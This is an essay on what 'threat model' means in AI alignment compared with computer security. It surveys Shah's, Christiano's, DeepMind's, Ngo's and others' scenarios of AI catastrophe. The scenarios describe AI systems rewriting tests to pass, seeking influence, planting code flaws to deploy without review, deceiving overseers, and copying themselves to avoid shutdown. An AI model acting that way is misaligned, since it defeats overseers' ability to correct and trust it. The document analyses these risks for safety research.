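Alignment researchers have no diagram to search, so they can only describe how companies might come to build powerful AI agents and what might then go wrong. Rohin Shah, who now leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, was an early advocate of calling such a description a threat model. At least one colleague credited him with bringing the term into alignment research.

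Rohin Shah made the case in a talk called "The importance of threat models for AI alignment". *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, an event announcement for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, lists the talk for 14 February 2021. In the abstract, Shah defines a threat model, roughly, as "a story detailing how we get from today's world" to an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

Shah wanted such stories because alignment researchers find it hard to decide what to work on. In 2021 they were mostly trying to prevent failures in machines that did not exist, so they could not just look for faults and fix them. A researcher with a good story can judge a project by how much it reduces the chance of the story coming true. In the coding-agent story, training rewards work that looks good to reviewers. A tool that helps reviewers recognize bad work would make that step less likely, while a tool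 that helps the agent write code faster would not.

### A development model and a risk model

In the slides for his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people get to AGI, and a risk model, which describes how AGI leads to existential catastrophe. He uses "AGI" to mean only a powerful AI system and is deliberately vague about how powerful.

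The researcher's story includes both a development model and a risk model. In the development model, companies train ever more capable agents by rewarding work that looks good. The risk model covers everything after that, from the agents' slightly wrong aims to the point where nobody can correct them.

Shah gives no formula, but his division corresponds to a simple one:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(D) × P(C | D)

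D means that people build powerful AI in the way the development model describes. C means that a catastrophe follows in the way the risk model describes. With invented probabilities of 0.6 for D and 0.05 for C given D, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

The multiplication works only if D is the same event in both places, which may be why Shah insists on using the same notion of AGI in both halves. Suppose someone estimates the chance that companies will build very powerful language models, then multiplies it by the chance of catastrophe from a perfectly rational machine that optimizes a single number. The product is a meaningful probability only if the language models turn out to be such machines.

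Shah then goes through cases where one half of the threat model is missing. One is the utility maximizer, a system that chooses whichever plan leads to the outcome it values most. Its risk model is clear, because power, survival and resources help with almost any goal. Researchers can therefore propose remedies, such as building systems that maximize less single-mindedly or that learn the right goal from human behaviour. But when Shah asks how likely real AGI is to fit this description, his slide shows a shrug emoticon and the words "no development model!"

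Shah has the opposite problem with two kinds of AI that people were building. These were deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, and language modelling, which he illustrates with "The chef cooked the" and a blank to fill in. He finds both plausible as routes to AGI, but he again has no answer when he asks what could avert the risk from such networks, because nobody has said what the risk is.

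Shah's own threat model, "bad generalization", has both halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, and the networks develop general skills. Then the world changes, as when a pandemic arrives. The AI uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large impact, but it no longer does what people want. Shah thinks AGI will more likely than not come from networks of this kind, though he considers this debatable.

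The story also gives researchers something to do. Shah lists five remedies:

- train on the right objective
- inspect the network to check that it has learned the right concepts
- search during training for situations in which it generalizes badly
- choose data and network designs that lead to better generalization
- detect unfamiliar situations and fall back on a safe policy

Shah's slides describe the remedies in more detail than the catastrophe. They do not explain how an AI that has a high impact and does the wrong thing goes on to ruin humanity's prospects, although his definition of a threat model requires the story to end there. He may have explained this when he spoke. He told his audience that "we don't yet have compelling examples of these models", and he repeated this on the last slide, after presenting his own threat model.

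In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah said there was no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he found the possibility plausible enough to justify a great deal of work. He was judging how likely the catastrophe is, so his comments don't directly update his 2021 verdict on the stories.

### Two stories of failure

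The best-known failure stories are older than Shah's talk. Paul Christiano told two of them in *What failure looks like* (2019) because he thought the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise was probably wrong.

The measurement story begins with trial and error, which works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful for these goals but helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. A police force, for example, can use AI to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually the easiest way to do so is to hide the force's failures and suppress complaints. Companies profit by manipulating customers, and legislators learn to look as if they are solving problems.

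For a while, people notice when their measures are flawed and choose better ones. Then the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they have to leave the choice of measures to trial and error as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a time. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

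In the influence-seeking story, some AI systems do have aims of their own. Training amounts to a search through many possible ways of behaving, and developers keep whatever scores well. A system that wants influence scores well, because pleasing the people in charge is a good way to gain influence. If those people give more power to systems that seem nice, they only make seeming nice a better strategy. Some early warnings appear, such as an automated company that disappears with its investors' money.

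Later, during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, some automated systems fail and cause others to fail. The influence-seekers now have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating, and people cannot get rid of them. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang".

The weakest step in Christiano's argument is the claim that training would produce influence-seekers rather than systems that simply pursue the intended goals. He says he doesn't know how often this would happen, though he finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default. He also writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. His argument depends on the general pattern, and a different disaster could set off the collapse.

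Readers disagreed about what the stories contained. One commenter complained that Christiano's wording led people to think no robot armies would seize control, and cited a Vox article as an example. Another worried that a vivid story would make readers forget the other risks. An attacker model should make clear whether the attacker has an army, but Christiano was trying to make a kind of failure believable. He had not called his stories threat models, though other people later did.

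### One threat or all of them

Less than three months after Shah's talk, Christiano took questions on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The researcher Neel Nanda asked why people had written so little about "concrete threat models for how AI leads to existential catastrophes", and whether any neglected ones would change researchers' priorities.

In *AMA* ("ask me anything"), Christiano replied that the answer depended on what counts as a threat model. He thought of a threat model as "a model of the space of threats", which everyone can make for themselves, and not as an item on a short list that somebody might discover. On this usage, a person who worries about ten different catastrophes has one threat model that covers all ten.

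Shah explained that he and Nanda used the term the same way. Researchers divide up the space of threats in some way, and each piece is a threat model. Shah meant this to resemble security, where engineers who face many kinds of risk describe one attacker with certain powers and call that description a threat model. The description probably covers only part of what they care about.

He then doubted his own analogy, adding in parentheses that security engineers might hope to choose a threat model that contains all the threats they expect in reality.

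His doubt is partly justified. A designer who builds an image classifier to allow for changes of up to 8/255 also covers every attacker limited to smaller changes, and she would like to cover every attacker she will meet. But engineers also leave out attacks they fully expect, as Rescorla's protocol designers did with attacks that only shut communication down. An attacker model may therefore cover only one piece of the space, as Shah first suggested.

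The alignment sense is closer to threat analysis than to the attacker model. Shah's threat model resembles one entry on the engineers' list of threats, and Christiano's resembles the whole list.

Christiano also tried the security analogy. A threat might be "this particular team of hackers with this particular motive". A threat model would be a looser description of the attackers: they may know one or two flaws that the software's makers have not discovered, they want to steal information or shut down a service, and they may have a helper inside the company who is not an administrator. He concluded that there are vastly more possible threat models than threats, even though the number of possible threats is itself vast.

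If a threat model picks out a group of threats, then n threats allow 2ⁿ possible threat models, counting the empty group. Ten threats allow 1,024, and 20 allow more than a million. Researchers who want a short list therefore have to decide which groups are worth discussing, and two teams may not divide the threats in the same way.

Christiano also remarked in the exchange that "threat models" seemed somewhat broader than concrete stories, or at least different from them. Nanda was surprised, because he had thought that much of the field's research was based on threat models. Someone who fears that AI systems will run the world in ways humans can't understand would do different work from someone who fears a single powerful system with a subtly wrong goal. Christiano agreed that most researchers have expectations about, for example, how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences.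 But people can hold and discuss those expectations without writing out a full story.

### How DeepMind's researchers judged the stories

Later that year, Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) began a series that used threat models as one of the main ways to sort the field's research. He described a common method in which researchers extrapolate from current AI to specific stories about how AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. They then identify problems in current or future systems that make those failures more likely, and try to solve those problems now.

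Nanda admitted that it is very hard to be specific about the future without being wildly wrong. He still thought a flawed story was a better guide than none, because research on such a vague problem can easily lose direction. A story about networks that learn the wrong goals was a major reason he himself went to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, November 2022) examines ten accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. It sorts them by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to catastrophe.

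The two technical causes are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, an AI exploits a flaw in the feedback it gets, as when the coding agent rewrites the tests so that its code will pass. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct, but the AI learns a goal that differs from the intended one in new situations. Suppose only the user wrote in the agent's task file during training, and the agent learned to obey whoever writes there. It would behave as intended until someone else got access to the file.

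These threat models describe two paths to catastrophe. A misaligned AI may seek power, or many systems may interact and cause a disaster that none of them aimed for.

| Technical cause | Path to catastrophe | Accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes together | Power-seeking | 5 | Christiano's influence-seeking story |
| Goal misgeneralization | Power-seeking | 2 | An AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it aligned |
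| Specification gaming | Power-seeking | 1 | An AI tampers with the sensor that reports its reward |
| Specification gaming | Interaction of many systems | 2 | Christiano's measurement story |

Placing the measurement story in the table took some interpretation. Christiano's later comments suggested that he had imagined power-seeking in it too, but the team analysed a version without it, partly because many readers understood the story that way and partly because that version differed most from the other accounts. This choice makes the table more useful as a map of possible research but less reliable as a record of what Christiano feared.

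*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a document from an internship at EffiSciences, calls the table's classification inadequate because some of the accounts need finer distinctions between technical causes.

In a companion post, the DeepMind team presented its own consensus threat model. In the development model, developers scale up existing deep learning and then fine-tune the result with human feedback. In the risk model, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together lead to a power-seeking AI.

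#### Shah's second attempt

One of the ten accounts, Shah's threat model "AI risk from program search", first appeared publicly in the review. The model shows what he meant when he asked for two halves.

Shah's development model replaces real training with a much simpler procedure. It starts with a neural network whose parameters, θ, are random. Each step draws a small random change, δ, and tests the network with parameters θ + δ. The change is kept if the network does better on the training task and discarded otherwise. This step is repeated an enormous number of times.

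Nobody would train a large network so wastefully, but Shah claims that whatever method leads to AGI will be a search of this general kind, with similar safety properties. The search has to be long, with frequent feedback, a wide range of possible programs, and a task so hard that only a very capable program does well. This description covers larger language models, training on tens of thousands of tasks at once, and many AI systems learning together in a complex environment.

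In the risk model, a program that lists possible plans, predicts their consequences, scores them and carries out the best would do well on many tasks. Considering every plan would take far too much computation, so Shah expects training to find an approximation of this program. The danger arises if the program's scoring differs from what humans want and more resources would allow much higher scores.

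The standard example is an AI that counts paperclips. Shah considers three plans:

1. Print a meaningless word forever. This produces no additional paperclips.
2. Spend the designers' money on an order for a million paperclips. This produces about a million, after which the designers notice and turn the AI off.
3. Obey the humans while secretly looking for a software flaw, then use it to spread to other data centres, prevent anyone from switching the AI off, and make paperclips. This produces an astronomical number.

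The AI chooses the third plan because that plan scores highest. It doesn't need to hate anyone to choose it, since humans with power over the future would use that power for something other than paperclips.

Kenton and colleagues, who include Shah, list several objections. The third plan is much more complicated than the others, so the AI may be less likely to think of it, although some dangerous plans are simple to describe. Shah needs a better argument that training would produce this kind of planning at all. He also leaves out most details of the training, so it is hard to say how likely the story is with existing technology.

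#### What counted as a strength

Leaving out those details was also an advantage, because the story would stay relevant if AI development took an unexpected turn. The reviewers saw the same trade-off in a report by Joseph Carlsmith. They praised it for encompassing many other threat models, but added that this could be a weakness because specificity matters. They also faulted it for lacking a development model, which made it hard to derive concrete research questions. Shah had made the same complaint about utility maximizers.

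Kenton and colleagues credited Christiano's influence-seeking story with fitting a future in which developers simply scale up existing methods. But they thought it was too vague about which systems society would automate and how those systems would fail. For example, they asked why governments would not keep humans in charge of military decisions. They also saw little evidence in 2022 that machine learning systems sought power of their own accord.

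The evidence for the measurement story was better, since social media companies already maximize outrage and many AI systems already learn from easily measured results. The difficulty was explaining why it would end in catastrophe. Without an AI that resists correction, people might go on improving their measures, and the outcome might not be much worse than a familiar society with selfish shareholders and corrupt officials.

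Some of the other criteria had nothing to do with whether a story was true. The reviewers gave credit for a style that suits newcomers, and criticized one account for being long and hard to follow. These would be odd grounds for judging a risk assessment, but they fit the review's purpose. In a note at the top, Kenton and colleagues say the team wanted help thinking of alignment projects and choosing between them, and warn against reading their lists as an all-things-considered judgement of the work.

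The note changes what readers can conclude from the lists. "It is hard to derive research questions from this story" is a good reason for a researcher to set the story aside, but not a reason to think the catastrophe is less likely. A story that suggests many good experiments may still describe something that will never happen.

### The term in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still tell such stories and call them threat models. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described having to explain to executives at Google and elsewhere, "What are we actually worried about; what are the threat models?" One of her examples, which she took from Shah, is close to the coding-agent story.

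In this example, developers reward a model whenever the company deploys a code change the model wrote. The model learns to get changes deployed, whether or not they do what people want. Reviewers miss the subtle faults in these changes and come to trust the model. They then give it wider permissions so that it can help with AI research, and no longer check every change. The model's best strategy is then to plant a flaw in the company's code that will let it deploy changes later without oversight.

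This scenario is much more specific than the stories of 2019. It identifies the reward, the mistake in what the model learns, and the permission that makes the mistake dangerous. An engineer could look for each in a real company. Dragan calls the scenario over-simplified and says there are many variations.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also keeps to the narrative sense. It responds to a call for "more detailed threat models" by mapping the causal steps that lead to several kinds of catastrophe, so that people can look for ways to intervene at each step.

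Elsewhere the term is only a label for a kind of threat. *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* (2026) describes how its author realized in June 2025, after four years of following AI safety, that they had no good answer to what the threats concretely were, only "some vague bugging anxiety". The author listed four threat models in about ten minutes, including misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and "World war with AI tools".

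These entries lack the detail of a story. "World war with AI tools," for example, leaves out who starts the war and why. But the list served Shah's original purpose of turning a general worry into something that can direct work. The author later merged the entries into three groups, then sorted them by whether the threat comes from humans or AI and whether one actor or many are behind it. This revealed gaps, such as a missing distinction between misuse by a small group and misuse by a state. Restricting access to AI may help against a small group, but it could strengthen a state that already controls the technology.

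*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, uses the term even more narrowly. It generates scenarios by combining 12 subject areas, such as national security, with three "threat models", for a total of 36 combinations. Each threat model identifies the source of a possible alignment failure. The "misaligned model" threat model, for instance, calls for a situation in which the AI can either behave well or protect itself, its goals or its freedom from oversight. This is an instruction for writing a scenario, and it does not describe a route to catastrophe or an attacker with stated knowledge and powers.

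These examples show that the narrative sense is no longer the only one in alignment research, though they are too few to show which sense is most common. Ideas from security are also becoming more influential. In June 2026, Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* reported that the company, where Shah leads the alignment work, had begun to plan for AI agents as it would for employees who might turn against it.

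## What changes when the term moves from security to AI risk

A security engineer can assume that attackers exist and start with what they can do. A company planning for disloyal employees, for example, doesn't have to prove that such employees exist, since courts convict some of them every year. When the company plans for its AI agents in the same way, it treats the agents as the attackers in an attacker model. Alignment researchers can't assume that such attackers will exist, because they disagree about whether training will produce anything like one.

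### The attacker as assumption and as conclusion

In the security threat model, the engineer can simply assume that a data thief wants customer records. Her claim that the agent would withstand him can be true even if no such thief exists. In the AI risk threat model, the agent learns slightly wrong aims because training rewards work that looks good. The researcher has to argue for this, because her account fails if someone shows that such rewards don't produce such aims.

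Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, discusses an example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using what they learned as the innate values of more complex machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, objected that such a machine would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. A security engineer could include an attacker who wants smiley faces in an attacker model without having to defend the choice. But Yudkowsky's objection is a prediction about what training produces, so it needs a defence, and Pope thinks it is false. He expects reward to reinforce whatever thinking led to it, which doesn't necessarily create a desire for more reward. He also doubts that Hibbard's scheme would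 work, but doesn't think that makes Yudkowsky's objection right.

The two also disagree about whether computer security is a good guide to alignment. Yudkowsky (2017) argues for the comparison in *AI safety mindset*. He concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'". To build an AI that isn't an adversary, its designers have to look for clever, unexpected ways it could get more of whatever it maximizes.

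His main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes the number arriving through its reward channel. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the channel and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get a higher reward by taking control of the channel from them. AIXI has not malfunctioned in this scenario, and no outsider has attacked it.

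Yudkowsky found a similar loophole in a suggestion by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI rewarded for improving how well it compresses its sensory data would do science and create art. The AI could earn far more reward by building devices that encrypt a long string of zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted string looks random until the key is revealed, and then it compresses to almost nothing.

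Yudkowsky thinks alignment is closer to cryptography than to bridge engineering, because a powerful AI would search through possible plans much as an attacker searches through possible attacks. A cryptographer's design has to withstand every attack, which is harder than finding one design that stands up. On this view, an AI designer should presume each new idea is flawed until it has survived serious attempts to break it.

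Pope doubts that intuitions from security carry over to machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance, whereas rearranging the steps of a cryptographic protocol could ruin it. They can also often double a model's size without changing anything else, but doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank would probably make the rocket explode.

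Pope's more important argument is that nobody is attacking the training process. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn what gets through. But a training method that produces good values 99 percent of the time will go on doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, doesn't search for ways around it. Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he denies that the possibility of such an AI makes today's training adversarial.

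A commenter under Pope's post replied that training may be neutral, but developers choose the data and rewards, and those choices largely determine whether the resulting system is an adversary. Yudkowsky was surprised that Pope had chosen to answer an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested that he instead respond to an item from Yudkowsky's own essay "A List of Lethalities".

Yudkowsky wants the first line of defence to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and Pope wants methods that don't create hostile intelligences, so they disagree mainly about how hard this is. Pope is right that a training method won't stop working because an attacker has noticed it. But if developers use his 99 percent method to train 100 models, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, even without an attacker. Whether that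 is acceptable depends on how much harm one failed model could do.

Yudkowsky's examples are convincing about ideal maximizers, but they don't establish that training produces such maximizers, which is the point Pope disputes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeat the complaint about the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares, which they say relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the matter, because their critics say their work will destroy the world.

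A reader who misses this difference can mistake a prediction for an assumption, or the reverse. If a researcher writes "the AI deceives its reviewers" as a prediction, a security engineer may take it as a harmless assumption and start designing defences. A sceptic may reject an attacker model because no AI has shown such hostility, even though its designer only wanted to know what would happen if one did. Some researchers avoid this dispute by specifying the AI model as the adversary, whether or not they expect it to be one.

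### Harm that nobody intends

Some accounts of catastrophe have no attacker. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. In this account, it is enough for machines to become the more competitive choice for almost every job people now do, even if no AI betrays anyone or suddenly becomes much more capable.

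Kulveit and colleagues first explain why the economy serves people at all. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for over a century. A person can buy coffee mostly because somebody pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on people's work and spending keeps it aligned with human wishes more reliably than boycotts or strikes do.

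If AI does the work instead, workers' wages and influence shrink. A government that taxes AI profits rather than its citizens' labour has less reason to care whether those citizens are represented. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

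The coding agent could play a small part in this. Suppose every software company has people check what its agents write. One company stops most of these checks, works faster and charges less, so the others must do the same or lose their customers. Each manager makes a lawful decision, and each agent does exactly what its user asked. Nobody could write an attacker model for this case, because there is no attacker whose goals, knowledge and powers it could describe. There is also no violation of the security policy, since the companies authorized every step.

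The argument depends on the claim that human influence has lasted only because economies and states needed human participation. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society without this need, so the claim can't be checked against a past case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers, the loss of human influence might stop too.

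Readers used to the security sense of "threat model" may look for a culprit and blame the AI or its makers. They might then recommend aligning each system better, which Kulveit and colleagues say is not sufficient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. According to the paper, much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI systems and whether people can still meet their needs, rather than in the systems themselves.

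The usual words for harm don't help much either. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects that "accident" suggests something unpredictable and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of doing so in return for a large personal benefit.

#### How DeepMind divides the risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use four areas of risk instead of two, and they name the main driver of each.

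| Area | Main driver | Example | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A hacker has an AI help him attack critical infrastructure. | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong. | Yes |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | An AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. | No |
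| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. | No |

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't supply alone. By their definition, changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented a structural harm. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment as an example, so that risk is explicitly outside the scope of their plan.

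The word "adversary" fits some of Shah and colleagues' cases of misalignment better than others. In one, a lending system has a statistical bias against applicants from minority groups. In another, a chatbot praises an argument more when the user says he likes it. Neither behavior requires a plan or any wish to escape correction. Shah and colleagues write that the model is in an adversarial relationship with its overseers only in their version of Dragan's code-deployment scenario, where it deliberately works around its reviewers.

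The difference affects how people should test each system. A bank can look for bias by submitting many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group. The lending system will not behave better because an inspector is watching, but a deceptive coding agent might. Someone who takes "adversary" literally could therefore test the lending system too elaborately, while someone who thinks of misalignment as ordinary bias could test the coding agent too simply.

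One defence of the label is that Shah and colleagues chose their areas by the remedies each one needs, and they warn that the areas overlap and may leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

Engineers already deal with harm that has no attacker, so a threat analysis of the power grid could easily include an overloaded line. Gradual disempowerment is harder to include because it has neither an attacker nor a particular system for engineers to diagram.

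#### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposes dividing the risks differently, without separating misuse from misalignment. He argues that as AI systems become agents, a person who misuses one will tell it to do something harmful, and from then on its behaviour could look the same as if it had acted without being told to.

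Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. A developer who wants to know whether a model will suddenly turn deceptive has much the same problem as one looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. In both cases, an unusual input drastically changes the model's behaviour. Similarly, an AI that sends another AI a secret message to make it misbehave is doing what a human does when tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

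He suggests focusing on a "misaligned coalition", which he defines as a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power by illegitimate means, such as a terrorist group or a lawbreaking company. He argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Defenders need to know how powerful the opposing coalition is. To keep terrorists from building biological weapons, a government might restrict openly available AI models. Against a hostile state, it might prefer more open models, because that state will have powerful AI anyway and open models could help the defenders. A misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is also a different threat from one that an army uses throughout its operations.

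The proposal works well for part of the coding-agent example. A reviewer who finds a planted flaw can remove it without knowing whether an employee ordered it or the agent thought of it. But what the company should do next depends on which it was. Dismissing the employee won't change an agent with aims of its own, and better alignment may even help a dishonest employee, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn. Using one name for misuse and misalignment makes that tradeoff easy to overlook.

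Ngo called the talk a provocation and said he had no clear classification of coalitions. His idea brings alignment closer to the attacker model, since a coalition has a goal and some power. For the same reason, it can't describe gradual disempowerment, in which nobody has to try to grab power.

### Worst cases and likely cases

A security designer can plan for the most damaging attacker in her threat model without predicting an attack. Writers on AI risk, however, often present a failure story and suggest that something like it will probably happen. A reader who doesn't know which kind of statement he is reading can mistake a worst case for a forecast.

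In his "Omni Test", Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. He uses the question to check the AI's design, though it is easy to misread as a forecast that someone will build such an AI. He compares the test with NASA's approach to software. If engineers find that a space probe's operating system will crash when seven planets line up, they fix it even though the planets will never line up during the mission, because the crash shows that something is wrong with the design. He argues that an AI that would hurt people if it were all-powerful has a similar fault, even if it will never have that power.

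Pope objects that no human could meet this kind of standard. He thinks enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make even the most moral person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He would instead judge people and AI systems by whether they avoid situations that would break their values. People generally try to avoid being tortured, and he thinks developers could give AI systems a similar preference much more easily than they could make them immune to every attack. His argument shows that failing against some imaginable input is weak evidence of bad values, but it doesn't refute the Omni Test, which concerns what an AI wants when it has unlimited power.

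Shah and colleagues plan for a more limited adversary. They assume that AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research, so they need to prepare only for the next few steps, not for arbitrarily capable systems. Their plan covers an AI that performs at least as well as the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. As in security, they plan for the worst case within a stated class of adversary. If capabilities grow less smoothly than they assume, an AI could fall outside that class before anyone has prepared for it.

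Their treatment of deceptive alignment shows how far concern and likelihood can come apart. In deceptive alignment, an AI knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people don't want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. Shah and colleagues call this the risk that concerns them most. They describe three factors that together could produce it:

- The AI becomes able to plan while it works, which they consider very likely as capabilities increase.
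- Training rewards some kind of misaligned goal, which they consider likely.
- The AI generalizes from its training to an undesirable long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

In an invented example, the first two factors have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the last has a probability between 0.01 and 0.3, each conditional on the factors before it. The product then ranges from 0.7 percent to almost 22 percent, which is too wide to be of much use to a forecaster. An engineer may still want a design that withstands a deceptive AI, because the harm would be severe and she can't wait for the evidence. Someone who hears only that DeepMind's researchers are "most concerned" about deceptive alignment may wrongly conclude that they expect it.

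The opposite mistake is to treat a forecast as a design requirement. For misuse, Shah and colleagues want threat modelling to produce realistic descriptions of the most plausible paths to harm and the expected damage. This is a sensible way to decide which dangers to address first, but it would be a poor specification for a defence, because an attacker who finds the most plausible path closed can take the next one.

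Suppose the company fears that its agent will plant a vulnerability to deploy code without review. It buys a tool that finds this type of vulnerability and declares the problem solved. The agent could still get bad code deployed by writing tests that are too easy, or by taking shortcuts where it has learned that reviewers seldom look. The company treated a good example of what could go wrong as a complete list.

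Yudkowsky retells a case from ordinary computing. Many companies sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control, presumably thinking that any replies would vanish harmlessly. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military sites in Iraq. A company that tried to predict this could have dismissed it as too far-fetched. It would have been easier to use an address the company owned.

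The best argument for focusing on likely scenarios is that nobody can plan for every worst case. If a designer assumes an attacker with unlimited powers, no useful product will pass, and she won't learn which fault to fix first. It makes sense to set priorities by likelihood and then judge the chosen defences against a worst case. A threat model can serve both purposes if its author states how likely the threat is separately from what the system must withstand.

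### Two meanings of "safe under our threat model"

Van Oorschot wants designers to write down what they leave out of a threat model. Failure stories seldom include such a list, and it would be strange to expect one in a story about a single catastrophe. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the story to say that a product is safe.

Suppose the coding agent's maker announces, "Our agent is safe under our threat model." If the maker means the engineer's threat model, the claim is that an outsider who can only plant text in bug reports has almost no chance of getting the customer records. If it means the researcher's, the claim is that the company has blocked the route to catastrophe she describes, for example by continuing to check every change and refusing to give the agent wider access. Both claims could be true, or only one.

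| What happens | Engineer's meaning | Researcher's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants text and obtains the customer records. | The claim was false. | The claim may still be true, since the story has no outsider. |
| An employee copies the records himself. | The claim may still be true, since the attacker was an outsider. | The claim may still be true, since the story has no thief. |
| The agent deletes a database by mistake. | The claim may still be true, since nobody attacked. | The claim may still be true, since the agent's aims were not the cause. |
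| The agent pursues its own aims, and nobody can correct it. | The claim may still be true, since no outsider was involved. | The claim was false. |

On either meaning, the announcement rules out only one of the four events, though a customer who reads it probably thinks it rules out all four. The engineer can make this clear by adding "This does not cover employees, mistakes or the agent's own aims." If the researcher doesn't mention employees in her story, the customer can't tell whether she considered them harmless, left them to a colleague or never thought about them.

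A claim that a system is "safe" also differs in scope. The security engineer's claim covers every attacker who fits her description, while the AI risk researcher's covers one path to disaster.

Writers on alignment can record exclusions. Shah and colleagues state that they leave out mistakes, structural risks, goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence, and they give reasons for several of these decisions. Security engineers sometimes forget to list what they have excluded. Recording exclusions is more useful in security mainly because the attacker's stated powers already provide a boundary. A reader can tell that a thief who can only file bug reports has no database password, even if the engineer forgot to say so. A story about an AI with the wrong aims has no such boundary, so readers have more trouble interpreting what it omits.

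### Whether it is enough to ask which sense is meant

Arguably, little of this is new. Shostack recorded two meanings of "threat model" at Microsoft in 2007, and engineers have managed with both. Even a careful security expert may combine them. Rescorla defines a threat model by its attackers, but his chapter on the threat model for AI also covers the unpredictable behaviour of AI systems that nobody is attacking. He notes that people conventionally call this a safety issue and malicious input a security issue, but that the line can be blurry. For instance, a user may unknowingly ask a chatbot for something its designers wanted to prevent.

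On this view, a reader who is unsure which sense a writer means should ask. This usually works among researchers, though most of them will recognize the security sense without asking if a threat model begins with an outsider and a bug report, and the AI risk sense if it begins with a reward and a wrong aim. Getting everyone to adopt a new term would take years of effort and prevent only brief confusion.

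In security engineering, "threat model" can mean the attackers or a list of what could go wrong. This ambiguity is easier to manage than the one AI risk writing adds, because both meanings normally concern the same product, which engineers can examine now. In AI risk writing, the term can also mean a story about how a failure happens, which may involve agents that nobody has built, at companies the customer has no dealings with. Switching between the security and AI risk meanings therefore changes what a safety claim is about, as well as how it is organized.

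Asking also works only if the reader notices the ambiguity and the writer is available to answer. A customer who sees "safe under our threat model" on a product page, or a director who reads it in a one-page summary for the board, has no particular reason to think that the phrase has two meanings. The loss is therefore small in a discussion between specialists and larger in a statement that other people rely on.

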